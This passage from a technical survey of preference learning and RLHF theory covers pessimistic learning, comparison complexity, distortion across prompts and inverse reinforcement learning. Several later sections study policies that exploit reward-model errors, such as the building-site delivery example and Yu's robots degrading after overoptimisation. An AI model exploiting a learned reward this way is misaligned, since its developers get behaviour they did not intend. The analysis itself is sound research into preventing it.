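| Footpath, padded | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The customer mistakenly picks the road in that one comparison with probability 27 per cent. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the road's weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, since nothing in the data contradicts it. The robot then takes the road and gets 1 less reward than the best delivery would give. Adding more comparisons of padding doesn't help, so the average regret stays near 0.27 however large the data set becomes. Zhu and colleagues prove a more cautious lower bound of 0.1.

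Their remedy is to make the learner pessimistic. It finds every set of weights that is plausible given the data, computes each policy's lowest expected reward across those sets, and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. The road's weight is estimated from one answer, so its plausible range is wide and includes large losses. The value of padding is estimated from thousands of answers, so a padded footpath delivery is worth almost 0.1 more than an unpadded one under every plausible set of weights. The pessimistic learner therefore picks the padded footpath delivery, although nobody compared it with anything. This works because the model assumes that padding is worth the same on both routes.

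Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a bound of the same kind multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best policy. The data don't need to cover every bad policy, because the pessimistic learner avoids options with little data. They also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can guarantee regret below a constant times √(m/n) on every problem. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. In their simulations of the four-action example, with 10 to 500 comparisons repeated 100 times, the error in the compared gaps shrank for both learners, but only the pessimistic learner's policy improved.

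Coverage can also guide the choice of which pair to compare next. Zhu and colleagues recommend the pair whose feature difference the earlier pairs cover least. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds that the same amount of uncertainty matters more when a pair is close to a tie, because a small error can reverse the predicted preference. Its method weighs the uncertainty about each pair against the estimated reward gap between its two options.

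Labellers can also rank several responses at once. The developers of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to them. Zhu and colleagues show that this method converges to the right weights if people follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Fitting the whole ranking directly is more accurate in large samples. Wang and colleagues calculate that ranking K items could cut the number of queries by a factor of about K. But their argument assumes that a person ranking many copies of the same two items would judge each pair of copies independently, which they consider improbable.

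### Asking only when the reward is uncertain

A fixed data set may miss the behaviour that matters, as it did with the footpath. One alternative is to ask a person about every run during training, but reinforcement learning can take millions of runs. Another is to learn the whole reward function first, but finding runs that cover every relevant situation can be as hard as the original learning problem. Wang and colleagues propose the Preference-to-Reward interface, which sits between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

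1. The algorithm produces a run and requests its reward.
2. The interface checks every reward function that still fits the answers so far. If they all nearly agree on how much better or worse this run is than a fixed reference run, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise the person compares the two runs many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a gap in reward through the link function, returns the gap, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

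The interface returns slightly inaccurate rewards, so the algorithm must tolerate small errors. Suppose it finds a policy with regret at most ε even when every reward is wrong by up to g(ε). Wang and colleagues prove that with the interface it needs no more runs than if it could see the true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most about

D² / [α² × g(ε)²],

up to logarithmic factors. D measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and for linear rewards it is close to the number of features. The important point is that this number doesn't grow with the number of training runs. In a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per run, the formula becomes S²A²H²/(α²ε²).

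The factor α is the smallest slope of the link function over all possible gaps in reward. Where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in the gap barely changes the answers, so measuring the gap takes many comparisons. The factor γ in the maximum-likelihood bound plays the same role. For the logistic curve, γ grows as follows.

| Largest gap in reward | Slope there | Factor 1/slope² in the number of comparisons |
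|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 490 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 485 million |

If the reward for each step can be as high as 1, the gap in reward between two runs can be as large as the number of steps, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of a run. The interface makes this worse by taking its reference run from a random policy. Once the algorithm has learned to act well, its runs beat the reference almost every time, so the answers contain almost no information about which of the good runs is better.

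Wang and colleagues conjectured that a finer analysis could weaken this dependence, and the lower bound from Zhu and colleagues doesn't show that it is necessary. But other researchers suspected it was unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) settled the question with an algorithm whose number of comparisons doesn't grow exponentially with the range of rewards. It also argues that a better analysis of the earlier algorithms would not have removed the exponential growth. Avoiding this growth matters for language models because one response is often so much better than another that people almost always choose it.

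Learning a complete ranking still takes many answers when some options are rarely chosen. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who see several options and name only the winner. In the worst case, the number of answers needed for accuracy ε grows at least like 1/(P × ε²), where P is the smallest probability with which any option wins. If the worst option wins once in 1,000 questions instead of once in 10, the lower bound is 100 times higher. A learner can avoid this requirement if it only has to find the best option, but not if it has to determine which of two very bad options is worse.

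### When the reward has no known form

The upper bounds on the number of comparisons needed all assume that the reward has a restricted form, often a weighted sum of known features. Without such a restriction, even perfect answers to a very large number of questions can leave the learner far from the truth. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) study an experimenter who asks about more and more pairs, so that the options in the questions come arbitrarily close to every possible option. The person answers without error and has continuous preferences. The full infinite set of answers would determine those preferences exactly, because they are continuous. But if the experimenter picks, after each answer, a continuous preference that fits all the answers so far, these picks can converge to complete indifference between all options.

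Suppose a parcel's condition ranges from 0 to 1 and the customer always prefers better condition. The learner asks about every pair of the values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and gets 36 correct answers. A reward function can have the right values at those nine points and still swing up and down between them. Adding more points can make the swings narrower without removing them. In the limit, every pair of conditions has some pairs right next to it that the fitted reward ranks one way and some that it ranks the other way. Chambers and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a fitted preference agrees with every answer about conditions strictly between 0 and 1 but ranks a condition of 0 above a condition of 1.

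They remedy this by assuming that preferences are monotone, meaning that the person never prefers an option that is worse in every respect, and by considering only fits with the same property. Suppose the customer prefers x to y. With enough questions, the learner will have asked about some x″ slightly worse than x and some y″ slightly better than y, and the customer will have chosen x″. Any monotone fit must then rank x at least as high as x″, x″ above y″, and y″ at least as high as y, so it ranks x above y. Chambers and colleagues prove that under these conditions every fitted preference converges to the true one. A version of the result that assumes strict monotonicity holds even if the learner can't tell whether the person strictly preferred the option they chose or was indifferent.

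These theorems guarantee convergence but don't give the number of comparisons needed. They also apply only to preferences, not to the reward functions the learner uses to represent them. For example, the functions x, x², x³ and so on all rank conditions between 0 and 1 correctly, but as the power increases they approach zero everywhere except at 1. Chambers and colleagues show that for any reward function representing the true preference, some choice of the learner's reward functions converges to it, but an arbitrary choice may not converge. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), by the same economists, extends the approach to people who make errors, and *Recovering utility* (2023) gives conditions under which estimates of the utility function itself converge despite mistakes.

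Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for amounts of money or the condition of a parcel, but it helps little with essays or conversations, because there is usually no agreed list of qualities they should have more of. A reward model for text therefore depends on other restrictions, such as the features it starts from and the kinds of function its network tends to learn. If those restrictions are wrong, more comparisons may not correct them.

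## Whether a learned reward yields a good policy

Zhao and colleagues prove that a learner can train a poor policy even with unlimited, error-free comparisons that it can request throughout training. The problem arises when one policy must respond to many prompts and can't give each of them its best response.

### One strategy for three prompts

Zhao and colleagues assume that a language model already has a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and that training on comparisons changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. They base this on evidence that such training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. They also assume that the language model sorts prompts into internal types and chooses a strategy for each type, so it treats all prompts of the same type alike.

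The table gives a version of an example from Zhao and colleagues in which a policy can't distinguish three prompts and has to use one of three strategies for all of them.

| Strategy | Utility on prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Here the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Strategy A wins, although C has the highest total utility. C isn't the best choice for any prompt, but it is never a bad one.

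Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF chooses the same winner as the Borda count. Fitting a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to the answers from all three prompts by maximum likelihood makes each strategy's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. When every pair appears equally often, the strategy with the most wins therefore gets the highest score. The fitted scores in this example are 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B.

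A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.4 on the first two prompts, its total would be 1.3 and A would be the best strategy, but every ranking would stay the same. Any rule that uses only the rankings must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

Distortion measures the loss as the utility of the best policy training could have produced, divided by the utility of the policy it did produce. Choosing A over C gives a distortion of 2.3/2, or 1.15.

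### How large the loss can be

Much larger losses are possible. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some utility function makes the distortion at least proportional to √m, where m is the number of strategies. The result requires far more prompts than strategies or internal types, but it holds even if the utilities on each prompt must add up to 1.

In the simplest case of the proof, the model can't tell any prompts apart. Suppose it has 100 strategies and the prompts are divided into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 ranks first for prompts in the first group, strategy 2 for prompts in the second, and so on. The learner sees these rankings and picks a strategy, possibly at random. At least one of the ten top-ranked strategies must then have a 10 per cent or lower probability of being picked. Say it is strategy 7.

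The rankings are consistent with utilities that make this a very bad choice. On prompts in group 7, strategy 7 could have utility close to 1 and every other strategy close to 0, while on all other prompts every strategy has utility of about 0.01. Always using strategy 7 would give an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The learner's average utility is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7. With √m groups, the same calculation gives a distortion of about √m/2. For models that can tell some prompts apart, Zhao and colleagues choose the groups so that every internal type contains a similar mixture of them.

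Errors in the answers don't always help. The Bradley–Terry formula used so far compares the exponentials of two rewards. Zhao and colleagues also consider a version with linear scores, which uses the utility u directly, so the person picks A over B with probability u(A)/[u(A) + u(B)]. They prove that the distortion can then grow in proportion to m. This bound is larger than the earlier one partly because the theorem lets some prompts have more total utility than others.

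Under the linear formula, the answers determine the ratio between two utilities but not their scale. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt produce the same 90 per cent preference for the better option as utilities of 0.09 and 0.01 on another, although the gap in utility is ten times as large on the first prompt. The exponential formula would give both prompts the same gap in reward, ln 9. The two formulas fit any set of answers equally well, because the reward in one is the logarithm of the utility in the other. A learner therefore can't determine from comparisons alone which formula to use when weighing one prompt against another.

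### Whether models are this limited

The theorem depends on the model being unable to tell many prompts apart. Let Q be the number of prompts, Z the number of internal types and Φ the number of ways of sorting prompts into types that the model could learn. Leaving out constants, the general lower bound on distortion is the smaller of √m and

Q / [√(Q × (log Φ + Z)) + Z].

With a million prompts, 100 types and log Φ = 100, the second expression is about 70, so √m is smaller until the model has nearly 5,000 strategies. With 100,000 types and log Φ = 100,000, the second expression falls to 1.8. With one type for every prompt, it is at most 1/2, which makes the bound trivial because distortion is never below 1. A very flexible way of sorting prompts also weakens the bound, even when there are few types.

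Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption by counting every variation of a mathematics problem as a separate prompt, which makes Q enormous. But variations of one problem usually need the same strategy, so treating them alike reduces utility only slightly. The proof also assigns prompts to groups at random, so the prompts that need a given strategy may have nothing else in common. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible utility function, but it doesn't show that ordinary human preferences cause losses of this size.

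Zhao and colleagues give evidence that real models face the problem. They used a language model to classify the backtracking (stopping to recheck or redo an earlier step) in DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems, and found that most of it corrected no error. They infer that R1 can't detect when its work needs checking, so it checks almost everywhere. If so, backtracking is a compromise like strategy C, useful overall but often worse than a direct answer on a particular problem.

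They also asked Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human labeller, to choose between two correct answers to the same question, only one of which included backtracking. On mathematics problems, it preferred the answer without backtracking 78 per cent of the time under standard labelling instructions, and 94 per cent of the time when the instructions just asked for the better response. On a second benchmark, the figures were 52 and 70 per cent. Since both answers were correct, preferring the more direct one was often reasonable. The experiment left out cases in which backtracking turned a wrong answer into a correct one, so it can't show whether a full set of comparisons would discourage backtracking overall.

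The impossibility theorem from Whitfill and Slocum, described earlier, needs much weaker assumptions than the theorem from Zhao and colleagues, because its proof uses just two feasible models that differ on two prompts. But it doesn't measure the loss, which could be trivial, whereas Zhao and colleagues bound it. Disagreement among labellers can cause similar losses, but neither theorem depends on it.

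### Adding cardinal feedback

Both pairs of results suggest the same remedy, asking people how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant with about log² m cardinal questions for m strategies. For 1,000 strategies, log² m is about 48, whereas scoring every strategy would take 1,000 questions. A score on one prompt gives no information about the stakes on another, so log² m is best read as the number of questions per prompt, which could still add up to a lot of work.

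Whitfill and Slocum tested whether using their willingness-to-pay amounts improves the trained model. In a test with two models that differed on only three prompts, people could say which model they preferred as a whole. A version of direct preference optimisation that used the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for the ordinary version. They then trained a larger language model on the real data. On held-out pairs, both versions favoured the preferred response about 51 or 52 per cent of the time. With each pair weighted by its amount, the figures were 57 per cent for the version that used the amounts and 53 per cent for the ordinary version. The version that used the amounts did worse on differences of style, at 56 per cent against 67. This pattern is expected if using the amounts shifts training from minor improvements to important ones,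 but the overall gain was small.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes other ways to collect the same information, such as having people record the strength of a preference on a slider, say which of two comparisons is easier, or sort items into tiers and state the distances between the tiers. Its own method avoids extra questions by using information already recorded alongside the answers. Many data sets also include labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that existing methods require an arbitrary choice about whether a strong preference counts two or three times as much as a weak one. It instead fits a statistical model that treats the labels as ordered categories and predicts the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85 per cent of the time.

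Asking for a score can be worse than asking for a comparison. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that ranking a set of items can require more coarse ratings than comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake. Yu found that when language models judged descriptions of simulated moon landings, comparing or ranking the landings was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than scoring each one from 0 to 10. The stronger of the two judges gave the same few scores so often that half of the pairs were tied. Asking how much better one response is than another therefore looks more promising than asking for a separate rating of each, because it keeps the comparison.

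### How fast more comparisons improve the policy

The worst case may be far from what a developer normally gets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study average gains in a model where responses have random rewards. Each response's true reward comes independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, and the trained policy's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy may not exceed K. The original policy chooses without regard to reward. The trained policy's expected gain over it is then

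gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on divergence gives the first part of the bound. To earn more than the average reward, the policy has to shift probability towards better responses, which increases its divergence from the original policy. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other part comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for a given prompt. The learner knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. It can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

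If every response is suitable for every prompt (p = 1) and the limit on divergence is too loose to matter, the gain is at most 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. A thousand times as much data raises the maximum by only 38 per cent because exceptionally good responses are rare, and the learner has to search through many more responses to find a better one.

The same ceiling applies to error-free and Bradley–Terry answers. This part of the proof doesn't depend on the data being comparisons, so knowing the exact reward of all 2M responses wouldn't raise the ceiling either. Cardinal feedback is valuable in the earlier examples because improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another. Here the learner can pick the best-ranked suitable response for each prompt separately, and the prompts have no hidden differences in importance.

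Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can get close to the ceiling by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which is 44 responses for 1,000 comparisons and 1,414 for a million. In large data sets, each response takes part in many comparisons, so errors mostly average out in its share of wins. As M and K grow, the gain from this method is at least about σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so when M rather than K limits the gain, this lower bound is below the ceiling by a factor of about √2.

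The result also suggests how far to optimise. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward first rises roughly in proportion to √K, then falls as the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM). One way to increase K is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its divergence is conventionally given as about log N − 1. Reaching the maximum divergence allowed for 1,000 comparisons would take about 5,400 responses per prompt, and for a million comparisons about 5.4 million.

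They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a person. A smaller language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs for the large model to label. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, to find the highest true reward that optimising against each reward model produced at any level of optimisation.

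For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, one based on √M explained 80.3 per cent and a straight line explained 57.1 per cent. The data clearly rule out linear growth with M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M for this model, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit.

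The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. In the theory, responses that nobody compared give no gain, but every response in the experiment's test was new, so all of the gain there came from the reward models generalising. The theory represents generalisation only loosely, through p. The true rewards also weren't quite normally distributed, and the labels came from a model whose errors and preferences may differ from a person's.

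### Small errors and large regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out data. This can be misleading because training changes which responses the policy produces. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that, for a given policy,

\|learned objective − true objective\| ≤ C × √(mean squared error of the reward model).

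The error on the right is an average over the training distribution, and C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. C² is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the training distribution. C is 1 when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the robot's training deliveries goes through a building site and breaks the parcel. The true reward is 0 for these deliveries and 0.8 for all others. The reward model is exactly right about the others but gives deliveries through the building site a reward of 1. Its mean squared error is only 1/10,000, and a test on 1,000 random deliveries would miss the mistake about 90 per cent of the time. But a robot that maximises the learned reward goes through the building site every time, so its regret is 0.8. C is 100 and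 the root-mean-square error is 0.01, so the bound is 1, which equals the difference between the learned and true rewards for deliveries through the building site.

If the building site were ten times rarer in the data, the mean squared error would be ten times smaller but the regret would stay the same. So no fixed test error, however small, guarantees low regret for every distribution of data. A guarantee is possible if every option appears often enough. For example, if each option makes up at least one in 10,000 of the data, a mean squared error below one in four million means that every learned reward is within 0.05 of the true one, so the regret is at most 0.1. This guarantee is of little use for language models, because most individual responses are far rarer than one in 10,000.

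A penalty for moving away from the original policy reduces the danger. Suppose the robot's original policy matches the training data. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the building site by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so the robot still goes there in fewer than one in 1,000 deliveries. With λ = 0.02, the factor is about 22,000, and the robot goes there 69 per cent of the time. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a prediction problem with exponential weights, in which errors on high-scoring responses count for far more than they do in an ordinary test. The pessimistic learner described earlier protects against the same danger by discounting rewards that rest on little data.

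Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it during policy training, giving more weight to comparisons of responses the new policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chat tasks. But reweighting can't provide evidence about kinds of responses that are missing from the data, so developers would have to collect new comparisons for those.

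Yu saw a policy exploit such errors in experiments with simulated robots. When a learned model supplied all the information about which actions were better, the policy improved for about 1.2 million steps and then steadily got worse. The model's accuracy on pairs of states stayed at about 67 per cent throughout and didn't reveal the problem, because the policy was exploiting errors about actions.

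A reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ranks correctly, can also fail to predict how quickly a policy improves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Suppose a reward model gives on-time parcels 0.501, late ones 0.5 and broken ones 0. It ranks every pair correctly, but a robot that almost never breaks a parcel would get almost the same score whether it was late or on time, so it would learn to be punctual very slowly.

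Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model might be right only about pairs that include one excellent response, which is enough to lead the policy to that response. The second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same dependence on variance.

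A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with the results of training policies on them. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In those cases, even the highest-scoring reward models often failed to help.

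### Training without a reward model

One way to avoid errors in the reward model is to train without one. Yu's ordinal credit assignment, introduced earlier, rewards an action according to how often its run beats the others from that moment on. Yu proves that the expected update is the ordinary policy-gradient update with the return replaced by a win rate. The win rate is against other runs still in progress at the same time, and the update gives less weight to late steps that few runs reach.

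Yu's earlier guarantee, that better actions get more credit in a deterministic environment, holds only when the agent's later behaviour is also fixed. If the agent acts at random later, its returns vary even though the environment is deterministic. In 300 random deterministic environments with such agents, the method ranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions (2.1 per cent) in the wrong order. Randomness in the environment can cause worse errors, as in the earlier example of a gamble that wins nine times out of ten but loses on average.

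The method tolerates some kinds of error well. In a simulated lunar lander, Yu reversed about a quarter of the answers. The final return fell only from 262 to 258 when the errors were concentrated near ties, but it fell to 70 when every answer was equally likely to be wrong. Near-ties were the main obstacle to finding exact weights, but here a wrong answer about two nearly equal runs does little harm. A wrong answer about a clear difference does more because it pushes the policy in a bad direction.

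Yu also trained reward models on the same comparisons. On the lunar lander, direct training scored 262 and training with the reward model scored 205, probably because the reward model could fit only about 70 per cent of the comparisons. On two tasks where it fit at least 99 per cent, neither approach was clearly better. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, standard training with the true reward scored 4,488, compared with 1,481 for the basic comparison method and 2,196 for its best version.

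These experiments mostly used comparisons calculated from a known reward. In a small test with a language model as the judge, Yu added a requirement that the hand-written reward did not include, to finish on the left half of the landing pad. All five training runs learned it, and at least 97 per cent of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27 per cent of attempts landed, compared with 92 per cent when the comparisons came from the true objective. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and when they were about equally bad, the judge did little better than chance.

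## Learning from optimal behaviour instead of comparisons

An engineer can also let the customer steer the robot and infer a reward from the customer's choices. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, usually assumes that the person acts optimally. Demonstrations contain some information that a ranking of outcomes lacks. For example, a customer who sends the robot down the road has chosen a gamble over a certainty, which rules out the rewards (3, 2.7, 0). But the choice doesn't show how much better the road is, or which route the customer would take if more parcels broke.

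### Which rewards make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The characterisation applies to a known environment with finitely many states and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives it from Bellman optimality, the principle that a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would improve it.

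Call the expert's action in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for another action a. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under the expert's policy. It equals the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state, so

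V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The current reward is the same whatever the expert does next. The expert's action is therefore optimal exactly when it leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average, or P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy. The same is true of any constant reward, because every policy is optimal when the agent's actions don't affect its reward.

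The condition can require very little, as a world with two states shows. Between deliveries, the robot waits either at the depot or at the customer's door. Each minute the customer chooses where it will be next, and always chooses the door. Both places offer the same choices, so their values differ only by the current reward, and the condition reduces to R(door) ≥ R(depot). Rewards of 1 at the door and 0 at the depot satisfy it, as do 100 and 0, or 0 and 0.

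Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for the reward that most separates the expert's policy from the alternatives (recounted in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). This rules out the zero reward, but it is a convention for breaking ties. The customer's behaviour gives no reason to think that their preference for the door is as strong as possible.

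### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding the right reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, with weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's expected return is then w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If the robot's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then for every such w

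|w·μ(robot) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(robot) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose the customer takes the road for 60 per cent of deliveries and the footpath for the rest. Then 48 per cent of parcels arrive on time, 40 per cent arrive late and 12 per cent break. A robot that produces the same proportions earns as much as the customer, whether the true rewards are (3, 2, 0) or (3, 2.7, 0).

Their algorithm finds a matching policy as follows.

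1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

After learning, the robot starts each run by picking one of the listed policies at random, with probabilities that bring its average totals within ε of the expert's.

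The expert's totals have to come from a finite number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's return is within ε of the expert's if the number of demonstrations is at least

[2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

With ten features and a discount of 0.9, returns can be as large as 10. This formula then requires about 12,000 demonstrations to come within 1 of the expert's return with 95 per cent confidence, and four times as many to halve the error. The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states, so the result is useful in large environments with few features.

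The theorem doesn't require the expert to be optimal, so it needs no assumption of rationality, but it guarantees only that the robot will match the expert's performance. The customer who mixes the two routes earns 2.24 on average, so a robot that matches them will also earn 2.24, although always taking the road would earn 2.4. If the true reward also depends on something the features leave out, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest amount left out.

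Feature matching also works poorly when the environment changes. If the city opens a tunnel through which every parcel arrives intact and on time, a robot matching the customer's old totals would have to break 12 per cent of the parcels on purpose. The robot needs some information about the reward to recognise that the tunnel is better.

Another response to the ambiguity is to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations and leave the choice of one until later. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe this approach in *Offline Inverse RL*. In most earlier work that took it, the learner could query the expert at will, whereas they study learning from data collected in advance.

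### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

Skalse and colleagues consider an optimal person who takes every optimal action with some positive probability. An action that this person never takes must be worse, so zero reward no longer fits unless the person does everything. Their theorem lets us construct all the rewards that do fit. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state, as its value, and then pick any rewards for which

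average of [R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s)

for the actions the person takes in state s, with a smaller average for the actions they avoid. The learner can find an optimal policy from any of these rewards. But the shortfall of a bad action can be any size, so the rewards don't show which of two bad actions is worse.

Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour therefore doesn't determine the ranking of all policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions. They also show that it matters how the person breaks ties. If the customer always takes the road when the routes are equally good, the learner can't distinguish indifference from a preference for the road. Zero reward is then again consistent with the customer's behaviour, and a robot that optimises it might do anything.

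Imperfect demonstrators reveal more about the reward than optimal ones, for the same reason that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses an action less often the more return it would lose if they acted optimally afterwards. A maximum-entropy person maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and takes their own future randomness into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that either kind of behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, provided that the learner knows β. Neither transformation affects how policies rank in the environment where the person acted, so a learner with the right model of the person can rank every policy there.

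Cao and colleagues count what is missing for the maximum-entropy person. With n states and k actions, a reward for each state and action consists of n × k numbers. In each state the action probabilities add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n unknown. Those n can be the values of the states. For any values v, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π:

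R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

Here λ is the weight on unpredictability, equal to 1/β. The ambiguity arises because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and behaviour in one environment shows only their combined value.

### Using the learned reward somewhere else

Suppose the customer with the two waiting places is a maximum-entropy demonstrator with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. They receive a reward of 1 for each minute that the robot begins at the door. Choosing the door earns them a reward of 1 a minute later, which is worth 0.9 now, so they choose it 71 per cent of the time. The table gives this reward function and two others that produce the same behaviour. The last column shows how often a less patient customer, with γ = 0.5, would choose the door under each reward function.

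| Reward for each minute at the door | Reward for choosing the door | Chooses the door, γ = 0.9 | Chooses the door, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71% | 62% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 71% | 43% |

Under the last reward, having the robot at the door is very valuable but sending or keeping it there is costly. The benefit outweighs the cost at a discount of 0.9, since 0.9 × 3 − 1.8 = 0.9, but not at 0.5, since 0.5 × 3 − 1.8 = −0.3. A robot that learned this reward from the patient customer and then optimised it with a discount of 0.5 would always wait at the depot, even though the door is better under the true reward. The three rewards differ by potential shaping, which is harmless only if the discount stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if actions make any difference to what happens next, demonstrations under one discount cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal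 policies under another.

Changes in the environment cause a similar problem through S′-redistribution. Suppose the learner has the right average rewards for both routes, 2.4 for the road and 2 for the footpath. It could still have learned rewards of 1 for an on-time parcel and 8 for a broken one, which also average 2.4 on the road (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8). If ice then raises the share of broken parcels to 50 per cent, the road's true average falls to 1.5 but its learned average rises to 4.5. The robot takes the road and earns 0.5 less on average than it would on the footpath.

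Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned average in the new environment could be anything. For the road, let x and y be the learned rewards for on-time and broken parcels, and let L be any number. The equations

0.8x + 0.2y = 2.4 and 0.5x + 0.5y = L

always have a solution, so some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the icy road an average of L. The same is true of every action whose outcome probabilities change.

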